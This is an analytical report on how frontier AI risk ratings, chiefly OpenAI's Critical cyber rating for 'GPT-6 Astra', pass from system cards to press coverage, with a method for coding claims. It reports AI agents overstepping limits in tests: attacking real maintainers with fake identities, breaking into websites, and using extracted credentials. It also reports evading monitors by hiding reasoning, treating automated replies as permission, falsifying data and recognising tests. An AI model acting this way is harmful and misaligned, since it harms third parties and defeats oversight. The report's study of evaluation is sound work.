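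Evaluators also restrict themselves. METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy in a post on how it protects confidential information. Only the researchers directly involved have information about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Staff are not supposed to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. Companies would probably share little without rules like these, but the rules may also prevent the people best placed to correct an executive's misleading remark from doing so.

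Outside evaluators can use confidential evidence in public by reviewing a developer's own report. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and published its opinion. Anthropic was still revising the report, so METR reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the second, and promised a new review if any changes materially affected its opinions. Tracking such changes matters because a company could otherwise obtain a favourable review of one version and publish another.

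*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators publish an audit card, a record of who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the results. The paper found that most existing reports omit important parts of this, such as conflicts of interest and the level of access. An audit card for SecureBio's work on Astra would have included the details about time, payment and publication that are missing from OpenAI's account.

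Two papers from 2026 propose ways to compare the depth of evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, defines three levels of access, from only querying the model with little other information about it to examining its internal workings with comprehensive information. METR's access to models' raw reasoning and to internal company information would probably fall in between. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that should hold up even if a company tries to deceive the auditors.

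Neither scheme lets evaluators demand access. A reader of METR's post on its four-company report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right while evaluations are voluntary. Legal requirements such as the independent audits in Illinois's new law could make evaluators less dependent on companies, although a company would still have some influence over an auditor it chooses and pays.

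### Mistakes by evaluators

Evaluators can also cause harm. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute had been testing seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges. It had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

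UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a volunteer maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

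Sol's two actions came from a single run, so one of its 35 runs was affected, compared with nine of 43 for Mythos 5. These figures should not be taken as general rates of misbehaviour, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. UK AISI also can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Some of the causes were UK AISI's own errors. In a number of runs, it set up the instructions incorrectly, which made the task appear impossible unless the agent exceeded its limits. It did not tell the agents to leave real people alone, and nobody monitored the runs live. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. But these errors don't fully explain what happened, because some agents behaved this way even with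 correct instructions.

UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It also said it was introducing live monitoring and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and that it intended to have METR review the incident independently. Its openness compares well with that of most companies. It described its own mistakes in detail and published further posts in October on the model's behaviour and UK AISI's security changes.

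Similar failures occurred at commercial evaluators. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed all happened in wrongly connected tests from one outside partner. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reported that OpenAI's models were mistakenly given internet access in a test by Irregular and broke into a real website with the same name as the test's fictional company. A source told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how tests with internet access would work. OpenAI and Irregular have since begun writing a guide to containing models during tests.

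## How risk ratings reach the public

Several people condense the explanation of a risk rating before the rating appears in a headline. OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity first appeared in a long system card. OpenAI condensed the card into a seven-point summary, and reporters wrote news stories based on both. At each step, writers left out details that affect what the rating means.

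### From the card to the summary

OpenAI kept two important conditions in its launch-day safety overview. It said that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access", and that the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to evade them.

The overview contains no results from UK AISI, Apollo Research or Irregular. The system card includes their results, some of which are less flattering than OpenAI's own. UK AISI found that Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside its assignment when given difficult simulated hacking tasks. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. According to OpenAI, Apollo didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, both because of these mentions and because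 it had only three days for testing. The overview describes Astra as "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol without mentioning Apollo's doubts.

OpenAI also replaced counts with a comparison. It simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and wrote in the overview that Astra received "roughly half as many" flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Gooding's article for the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, or about one flag per 1,600 tasks and one per 740. The comparison is accurate, but it doesn't show that both rates were very low, or that Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In one case, Astra extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages.

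### From the summary to the news story

The Reuters story *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) didn't mention the Critical rating. It opened with OpenAI's warning that Astra sometimes tries to evade human monitoring. OpenAI's main evidence was that its monitors often missed what the model was doing when OpenAI had told it to hide its actions. That evidence concerns Astra's ability to evade monitoring, while the warning sounds like it describes a tendency to do so.

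One OpenAI test partly supports Bensinger's wording. When OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor would read its reasoning, Astra wrote down disproportionately little of it, which occasionally let it escape notice. But Bensinger also wrote that Astra was more likely to conceal its reasoning intentionally, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI makes. OpenAI found that when nobody pushed Astra to hide anything, its reasoning was harder to monitor mostly because it was shorter and less informative. Astra also described some of its shortcuts more vaguely than Sol did, but OpenAI didn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment.

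Two days before the launch, OpenAI officials briefed reporters on the rating. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, a syndicated report on the briefing, said that Astra had triggered tougher safeguards but never used the word "Critical". It also said that to reach the threshold, a model must be able both to find and use new flaws and to plan and carry out new kinds of attack. Under OpenAI's definition, either ability is enough. Readers would therefore think the threshold was harder to reach than it is.

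The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* gave the definition correctly but incorrectly explained one of the most serious results. OpenAI's experts had found that Astra could break into a hardened browser and achieve "unsandboxed code execution". The article described this as running code without first testing it in a separate environment, which sounds like a skipped quality check. A browser's sandbox keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. Astra's attack got through the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

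News coverage of test scores can also easily leave out the test conditions. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for Sol. It didn't mention that the test gives the model known flaws, the patches that fixed them and debugging tools. A flaw counts as fully exploited if the model succeeds in any of five attempts. OpenAI also suspects that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled.

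OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards, so the perfect score doesn't describe what an ordinary customer can get the model to do. The public version refuses to write working exploits. Android Central reported these refusals, so a careful reader could work out that the score came from a different setup.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, publishes AI-generated summaries of news about AI incidents and hazards. The summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* describes Astra as capable of "hacking well-protected systems" but leaves out the rating and the condition about tools and access.

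| Account | Names the Critical rating | Mentions the need for tools and access | Mentions that safeguards were off in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Business Standard** | No | Yes | No test scores |
| **Bensinger** | No | No | No hacking scores |
| **OECD** | No | No | No test scores |
| **Android Central** | Yes, as a "threat level" | No | No |
| **The Indian Express** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Gooding** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

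Both accounts that kept all three details are long explanatory articles. Six accounts are too few to show what is typical of the press.

### Two headlines from one card

Android Central and Gooding used the same launch documents and drew nearly opposite lessons in their headlines.

| | Android Central | Gooding |
|---|---|---|
| **Message of the headline** | OpenAI has the hacking risks "in check" | Astra attempts attacks on open-source maintainers in testing |
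| **What it is about** | Residual risk | Propensity |
| **Basis** | OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards are sufficient | UK AISI's simulated hacking tasks |
| **Missing from the headline** | The judgement is OpenAI's own | The maintainers were simulated |

The Critical rating describes a model's capability, which neither headline is about. Both headlines are defensible, because a model can behave badly in some tests and still be reasonably safe to release with good safeguards.

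"In check" is the weaker of the two because it presents a company's opinion of its own safeguards as a fact. Android Central weakened the claim further in the next line by noting that Astra can hide its reasoning from monitors. Gooding adds that OpenAI's monitoring runs while the model works instead of approving each step, so Astra could do harm before the monitor stops it.

Gooding's headline is accurate but easy to misread. A *supply chain attack* plants malicious code in software that other programs depend on. In UK AISI's test, Astra wrote malicious contributions, invented identities and made some honest contributions first to gain trust. Other AI models simulated the results of all its actions, so no real maintainer was involved. UK AISI's accident with Mythos 5 in July did involve a real maintainer, and readers who remember that news could easily assume that Astra's test did too.

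The headline also doesn't show how much the behaviour depended on the instructions. Astra acted this way in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more clearly ruled it out. It often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and UK AISI was still investigating whether that influenced its actions. Gooding explains all of this in the article. Socket sells protection against supply chain attacks, which may be why the headline featured this finding rather than one of the dozens of others in the card.

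A third headline, on the technology site TechRadar, included a motive for OpenAI's decision. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) continues in full "releases it anyway because it took 'years of research and big bets'". Three days earlier, OpenAI had justified the release by saying that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Readers may doubt that reason, but the headline replaces it with one that makes OpenAI look reckless.

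The reporter isn't always responsible for a story's headline. Business Standard notes under its syndicated story that its own staff may have changed the headline and picture, while the text came from an automatic feed.

### Lost hedges and copied mistakes

An article can quote a developer's hedge but leave it out when explaining the rating. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted both a hedged company statement, in which OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out the High level, and a firmer one from Sam Altman. Fortune based its explanation on Altman's, writing that the rating meant OpenAI "believes" the model is good enough to cause real harm.

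In the same month, Anthropic wrote in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways" in certain tests where it operated a computer. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quoted those words under its alarming headline. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* omitted the qualifier from its AI-generated summary box, which is labelled as reviewed by the newsroom and states that the AI "assisted in chemical weapon development". The box mentions tests, but someone who saw only the headline might think that Claude had helped a real weapons programme.

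Both headlines are also about misuse, but Anthropic wrote the report to assess the risk of sabotage, in which the model undermines people's work of its own accord.

Other mistakes spread because one outlet relied on another. On 14 August, SiliconANGLE reported that the second of the "threat models" in Anthropic's new risk report covered "smaller hazards". Three days later, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated the phrase and credited SiliconANGLE. The phrase is wrong because this threat model, which is for alignment risk, concerns a global catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a detailed post on the report, counts three threat models instead of two and describes all of them as catastrophic.

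Anthropic had raised its estimate of a catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", but SC Media's readers would think that a minor problem had become slightly more serious. The mistake is understandable, because tampering with a company's systems sounds minor compared with building a biological weapon. Comparing the two articles would not have revealed it, because the second had copied the first. SC Media also dated Anthropic's disclosure of the break-ins to June, but Anthropic made it on 30 July.

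Another type of error comes from using an old version of a framework. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* listed "harmful persuasion" among the areas covered by the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had removed persuasion sixteen months earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. OpenAI still includes "harmful manipulation" in a separate document on legal compliance, but its models can no longer receive a High or Critical rating for persuasion. Help Net Security correctly reported the more important point, that OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical capability and had not yet classified Astra at that level.

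AI-generated summaries can also invent a connection between two facts. According to the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), Anthropic would not release Model 2 because of increased concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Axios reported the same day that Anthropic had no plans to release the model and had raised its risk rating, but didn't say one caused the other. SC Media noted that Anthropic was using Model 2 heavily in-house. That would be odd if fear of misalignment had prevented its release, since Anthropic worries most about models with wide access inside an organisation. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and says it doesn't represent the organisation's official views, but readers may still trust it more because of where it appears.

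### What readers make of the words

News coverage shows what people could have read about a rating, but not what they believed afterwards. Articles do give some evidence of how their writers understood the terms. Android Central mistook a capability level for a "threat level", and in January the news site VOI took "High" to mean an improvement in security. Both writers were paying more attention than a typical reader, so others have probably made the same mistakes, but examples like these can't show how many.

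"Critical" is easy to misread because it sounds like the top level of a familiar warning scale. A severe weather warning means people are in danger now and should act, but OpenAI's rating describes only what a model can do and doesn't rule out a release. Someone who reads the rating as a warning won't understand why OpenAI released the model, which may be part of the appeal of a headline like "releases it anyway".

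Psychologists have studied a related problem in climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) officially defines probability terms such as "very unlikely", which means a chance below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and put numbers on the terms. The volunteers' answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when they could consult the definitions.

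*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) repeated the exercise in 24 countries. People generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read "very unlikely" as too high a probability and "very likely" as too low. Their answers came closer to the intended meanings when the sentence itself included the numerical range.

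These findings probably matter for Anthropic's "low" and "very low", which have no official numbers. Even a modest misreading could be serious when the risk is of a catastrophe. If, hypothetically, a company used "very low" to mean one chance in 10,000 and a reader took it to mean one in 20, the reader would overestimate the risk 500-fold. The climate studies can't show that people misread Anthropic's phrases this way, though, because those phrases cover both probability and harm, while the IPCC's terms cover only probability.

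Risk ratings that combine a level with a comparison may also be reported only in part. In April, Anthropic called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Headline writers could accurately report either that the risk was very low or that it had risen, but neither headline would convey Anthropic's added statement that it would have to speed up its work on reducing risks to keep them low.

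General opinion polls can measure how many people worry about AI or distrust the companies that make it, but they can't trace those views to a system card, an executive's post or a headline unless they also record what people have read. Researchers could instead run an experiment in which they randomly assign people to read OpenAI's overview, Android Central's headline or Gooding's, then ask them what Astra can do, what it tends to do and how safe it is to use. Differences between the groups' answers would show how much the wording matters, and a fourth group that read the full definition of Critical would show whether explaining the term helps.

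## Comparing the channels for accuracy and consistency: the case of GPT-6 Astra

Confusion about a rating can come from the developer as well as from reporters. The developer's own documents can conflict, and outside evaluators can find things that the developer left out. To find out how often this happens, a researcher has to compare individual claims, because one document usually mixes firm findings with guesses and opinions.

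*Consistency* means that statements agree with each other within a document, across channels and over time. *Accuracy* means that a statement agrees with the best evidence available later. If a company gives the same wrong score in its system card, blog and press briefing, its statements are consistent but inaccurate. If it then corrects only the system card, they become more accurate but less consistent.

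A company can change its position in response to new evidence without being inconsistent. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" in August and its firmer finding in September could each have been true when OpenAI made them.

### Splitting documents into claims

The method starts by separating the claims within a single sentence, because evidence could support one and undermine another. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra was "far more likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect explicit restrictions and to stay within its authorised scope, which made it OpenAI's "most aligned model to date". Two of the three claims in that sentence compare Astra with Sol on a particular kind of behaviour, and the third compares it with every earlier OpenAI model on alignment in general.

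For each claim, the researcher records several details.

| Detail | Examples from Astra |
|---|---|
| **Model version** | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have separate results |
| **Domain** | Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry |
| **Subject** | Capability, conduct or residual risk |
| **Level or number** | "Critical", or 86 challenges out of 226 |
| **Hedge** | "Cannot rule out", "believe" or "determined" |
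| **Safeguards** | Off, on, or relaxed for vetted users |
| **Date** | 7 August or 1 September |

The effect of Astra's safeguards depends on who is asking, so describing them simply as "on" or "off" is not enough. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that the model normally completes 2.4% of requests to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. For users vetted through a programme called Daybreak Blue, it completes 92%. It can therefore be accurate to say either that Astra almost never writes exploits or that it usually does, depending on which users are meant.

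The researcher then pairs claims about the same model, domain and subject, and gives each pair one of four labels. A pair is an *agreement* if both claims would lead a reader to the same conclusion, and a *contradiction* if they can't both have been true when they were made. It is an *omission* if one claim lacks a level, hedge or condition that would change the reader's conclusion. It is a *different question* if the claims measure different things.

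The last two marks need strict rules. A one-page summary leaves out nearly everything in a system card, so coders should mark an omission only if it matters to the conclusion. Any two tests differ in some detail, so a lenient coder could mark every conflict as a different question. Coders should use that mark only after naming the difference and explaining how it could have produced the different results.

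Finally, the researcher measures delay, the number of days between a claim in one channel and the matching claim or correction in another.

### Checking the coders

These decisions take judgement, so two people should mark the claims separately before they discuss them. The share of claims on which they agree makes them look better than they are, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

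*κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)*

Here *p_o* is the share of claims on which the coders agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each mark. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two coders sort 40 claims into consistent and inconsistent.

| | Coder B: consistent | Coder B: inconsistent | Total |
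|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: consistent** | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| **Coder A: inconsistent** | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| **Total** | 27 | 13 | 40 |

The coders agree on 34 of 40 claims, so observed agreement (*p_o*) is 0.85. Each marks 27 claims, or 67.5%, as consistent. By chance, both would choose "consistent" 0.675 × 0.675 = 45.6% of the time and "inconsistent" 0.325 × 0.325 = 10.6% of the time, so expected agreement (*p_e*) is about 0.56. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.66, which means agreement is roughly two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

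Kappa can drop sharply when nearly all the claims fall into one group. If the coders had again agreed on 34 claims, but had marked 33 of them consistent and one inconsistent, *p_e* would be 0.82 and kappa 0.17. Most claims in a careful system card are probably consistent, so researchers should publish the full table of marks along with kappa.

Two coders who both think "Critical" describes residual risk would make the same mistakes and still agree, so a high kappa doesn't show that the coders are right.

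### Astra's cybersecurity rating, August to December

| Date | Source | Claim about Astra | Hedge or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 August** | OpenAI's post | It may have reached Critical | "Cannot rule out" |
| **1 September** | OpenAI's post | It meets the Critical threshold | "Believe" |
| **3 September** | OpenAI's safety overview | It meets the Critical threshold | None on the verdict |
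| **3 September** | System card | It reaches Critical | "Determined" in one passage, "believe" in another |
| **3 September** | Irregular's results in the card | It solved 86 of 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34 | No success against fully hardened targets |
| **28 September** | UK AISI's post | It attacks outside its assignment more often than earlier OpenAI models | In simulations |
| **1 December** | UK AISI's post | It took over a hardened network in every completed run | Simulated network, safeguards off |

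OpenAI reached its initial "cannot rule out" conclusion on the night of 6 August and published it the next day. It did not publish the full evidence until it released the system card on 3 September.

OpenAI's statements about the rating are consistent. Its wording became more confident as it gathered evidence. On launch day the wording still varied between "believe" and "determined", but both express a positive finding.

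OpenAI's plain-language explanation of Critical is looser than its definition. One way to meet the definition is to exploit flaws "of all severity levels" in critical systems "without human intervention". In its overview, OpenAI refers instead to well-protected systems and to a model that works "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed occasional human help would fit the explanation but not the definition. The post of 1 September includes both versions, but the overview, which most people are more likely to read, has only the looser one. A strict coder would therefore mark an omission.

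OpenAI also described one of its main tests in two slightly different ways, though the rating doesn't depend on which is right. On 1 September, it wrote that Astra had found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them into one attack. In the system card, it wrote that the model had found several flaws and used one of them to finish a working attack. These accounts could both be true if the last flaw completed a longer chain, but the first makes the attack sound more elaborate.

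The 1 September post also left out a complication in the browser test, which OpenAI disclosed in the card two days later. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but against a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections. OpenAI's experts then asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The omission was fairly harmless because the final result matched the post's description.

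### Do outside tests support the word "hardened"?

A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or if it can carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI doesn't define "hardened", so a coder has to judge whether each test's targets qualify.

The browser and operating system tests are OpenAI's best evidence for the first route. Its experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. They did point it to the official browser after noticing the missing protections, but this human intervention seems a weak reason to discount the result, because it gave Astra a harder target and no help in reaching it. A better reason is that the card describes only two targets of this kind, which is hardly "many". There may have been others, since OpenAI writes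 that its targets included these two.

Irregular tested Astra on a broader range of real software and hardware, with no planted flaws, and had sorted the challenges by expected difficulty.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 14% | 63% |
| **Medium** | 15% | 30% |
| **Hard** | 17% | 39% |
| **Elite** | 0% | 0% |

Overall, Astra solved 38% of the challenges and Sol 15%. Irregular found that Astra could exploit previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device. This is good evidence that Astra's ability isn't limited to one or two kinds of software.

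Irregular's tests are weaker evidence about hardened targets, because Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and had switched off the sandbox in the browser case. Its difficulty labels aren't perfect, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, but the seven Elite challenges do seem distinctly harder. Astra failed all seven, which would happen only about 3% of the time if they were no harder than the Hard ones.

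In the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra broke into a hardened browser and that an outside company, Irregular, saw it defeat no fully hardened target. The tests differed in ways that could explain this apparent contradiction. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, and ran the browser test for 41 hours in total. Irregular reported working in sealed environments without public internet access. "Fully hardened" may also be a higher bar than "hardened". The mark "different question" is therefore fair. Still, a reader who had only Irregular's results in September would have had good reason to doubt the rating.

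The strongest outside evidence came 89 days after the launch. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the network and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review its design.

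The models' goal was to take control of the network's research section, and they had no instructions on how to do it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that a twelfth ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and Sol in none. Eleven runs is a small sample, but the result is convincing because even a model with a 76% chance of success on each run would succeed in all 11 only about one time in 20.

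This fits the second route to Critical quite closely. Astra had only a broad goal, the network was hardened, and Help Net Security reports that the agents devised new techniques. A typical successful run by Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The results also separate the two models as OpenAI did when it rated Sol High and Astra Critical.

The test had several weaknesses. The simulated network had automated protection but no security team to notice and respond to an attack. UK AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether Astra could have got into the network from outside.

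The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

Even with these weaknesses, OpenAI's rating looks accurate on the evidence available in December. Either route is enough to meet the threshold, and Astra very probably meets it by the second. For the first route, OpenAI has shown Astra succeeding against two hardened targets and Irregular has shown it succeeding against a variety of less protected ones, but no outside evaluator has shown it defeating *many* hardened systems.

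A coder relying on press coverage could easily have missed this. Mathur describes Zero Energy as a "weakly defended" network, the phrase UK AISI had used for The Last Ones, its much easier range from the spring. If that description were accurate, the December result would have no bearing on the word "hardened".

### Conflicting evidence about Astra's conduct

In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, each model completed the final step of tasks from the staff's past work, and an AI monitor graded any misconduct from 0 to 4. Flags count as serious from severity 3, the level for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, a gap that would be very unlikely if the models were equally likely to misbehave.

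Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and this suspicion might have improved its behaviour. But when OpenAI left out every task in which either model voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. A bigger weakness is that OpenAI judged misconduct from the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is shorter and less informative than Sol's, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misconduct. Many of the worst actions would have been obvious even without detailed reasoning, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

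UK AISI's supply-chain test appears to show the opposite. OpenAI's system card reports a 12% rate of such attacks for Astra, or 0.4% under clearer limits, but no figure for Sol. UK AISI added the comparison with earlier models on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports completed attack rates of 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

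The 29.2% is more than double the card's 12%. UK AISI was still running experiments when the card came out, so it may have changed the test or counted results differently. Neither the card nor Help Net Security explains the difference. A coder should record both figures and leave the pair unmarked.

| | OpenAI's coding simulation | OpenAI's planted-target test | UK AISI's supply-chain test |
|---|---|---|---|
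| **Task** | Ordinary coding work | The hardest problems from a hacking benchmark | Difficult hacking challenges after earlier attempts had failed |
| **Misconduct** | Actions a user would strongly object to | Attacking nearby infrastructure planted by the testers | Completing an attack on an outside software project |
| **Astra's rate** | 0.063% | 0% | 29.2% |
| **Sol's rate** | 0.135% | 55.4% | 6.3% |

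OpenAI's coding simulation estimates how often a model misbehaves in everyday work, where serious lapses are rare, while UK AISI's test examines what the model does under pressure, with an opportunity to cheat and its hacking filters off. A model could be more reliable than its predecessor in everyday work and still behave worse under the UK AISI test's conditions.

The planted-target test is much closer to UK AISI's. Both give the model a hacking task it will probably fail and a way to make progress by attacking something it shouldn't. Yet Sol looks far worse than Astra in one test and far better in the other.

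Skill could explain part of this, because UK AISI's figures count completed attacks and Sol may have attempted some that it couldn't finish. Astra's suspicion that the environment was simulated may also have affected the results. UK AISI calls this the main limitation of its results, although it thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The planted targets may also have been unrepresentative. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match that test but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions during training. Astra may have learned to recognise some kinds of forbidden target better than others.

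In its sentence of 1 September, OpenAI claimed that Astra respects *explicit* restrictions. This fits UK AISI's results fairly well, since attacks nearly disappeared once the limits were clearer, although no published figure shows how Sol behaves under the same limits. OpenAI also claimed that Astra is more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope, but UK AISI found a realistic situation in which the opposite was true. The wording "in our evaluations" makes OpenAI's claim literally correct, but most readers would take it as a general statement about the model, which UK AISI's finding contradicts.

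The claim "most aligned model to date" is too vague to contradict, because it sums up many tests and nobody has said how much each one should count. Some other outside results support it. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. However, Apollo warned against reading much into low rates of misbehaviour. UK AISI itself found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being told to.

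The rates for the supply-chain test also omit that Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. So Astra was better than its predecessors at recognising that it needed permission, but it still attacked more often.

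### What OpenAI changed in the card

| Date | Change to the card |
|---|---|
| **9 September** | More on the limitations of the alignment tests |
| **9 September** | A clearer account of how OpenAI measures a model's reasoning about grading and monitoring, with one chart removed |
| **22 September** | Corrected health scores |
| **22 September** | A new appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
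| **22 September** | Scores on updated versions of some alignment tests |
| **29 September** | A new appendix on dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, which run on Astra |

None of these entries changes a risk rating. OpenAI made the most important concession in the first one, six days after the launch. It added that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider this lack alongside the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and the model's awareness of tests.

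The concession matters most for the planted-target test, in which Astra made no attacks. The card now warns that this test involved only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks. The card's text also doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't tell how strong this evidence is. If there were 300 runs, a model with a 1% chance of attacking in each run would still have about a 5% chance of making no attacks.

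UK AISI's post gave an example of such a different setting 19 days later. OpenAI deserves some credit for having already warned in the system card that one might exist, but the 1 September post still presents the zero with only a note that the tests didn't reflect normal use. The next entry in OpenAI's change log, the day after UK AISI's post, was about dots, and the log contains no update adding UK AISI's comparison with Sol.

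The updated tests of 22 September show why coders need to record the version of a test. OpenAI has published three figures for how often Sol attacked the planted targets: 56% in the 1 September post, 55.4% in the main part of the card and 59.6% in the new appendix. Astra's rate was zero each time. The first two Sol figures are the same result with different rounding or a slightly different set of runs, and the third comes from a revised test. A coder who recorded only the model and the percentage would wrongly mark a contradiction.

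### Why accuracy is hard to score

OpenAI's August statement about Astra, "We cannot rule it out," would have been accurate even if the model had later turned out to be below Critical, because it described what OpenAI knew at the time. Only someone with access to OpenAI's internal results could check that claim. The absence of harm can't refute a precautionary rating either, because such a rating doesn't predict that harm will occur.

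A pattern over many ratings would be more informative than a single one. If a company said "cannot rule out" about 20 models, it would look too cautious if later evidence put all 20 well below the threshold, and slow to admit what its models could do if most turned out to be above it. OpenAI has made only one such statement about Critical cyber capability that later evidence has tested, which is far too few to judge its record.

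Safeguards make real-world outcomes hard to interpret. If nobody uses Astra for a major attack, the model may be less capable than OpenAI thinks, the safeguards may have worked, or capable attackers may have used something else. Tests with the safeguards off avoid this problem, so Zero Energy is better evidence about the rating than months without a major attack. But those tests can't show whether the public version is safe.

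Incidents can be just as ambiguous. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. Help Net Security mentions the case but doesn't say which model was involved, so a coder couldn't count it for or against any claim about Astra.

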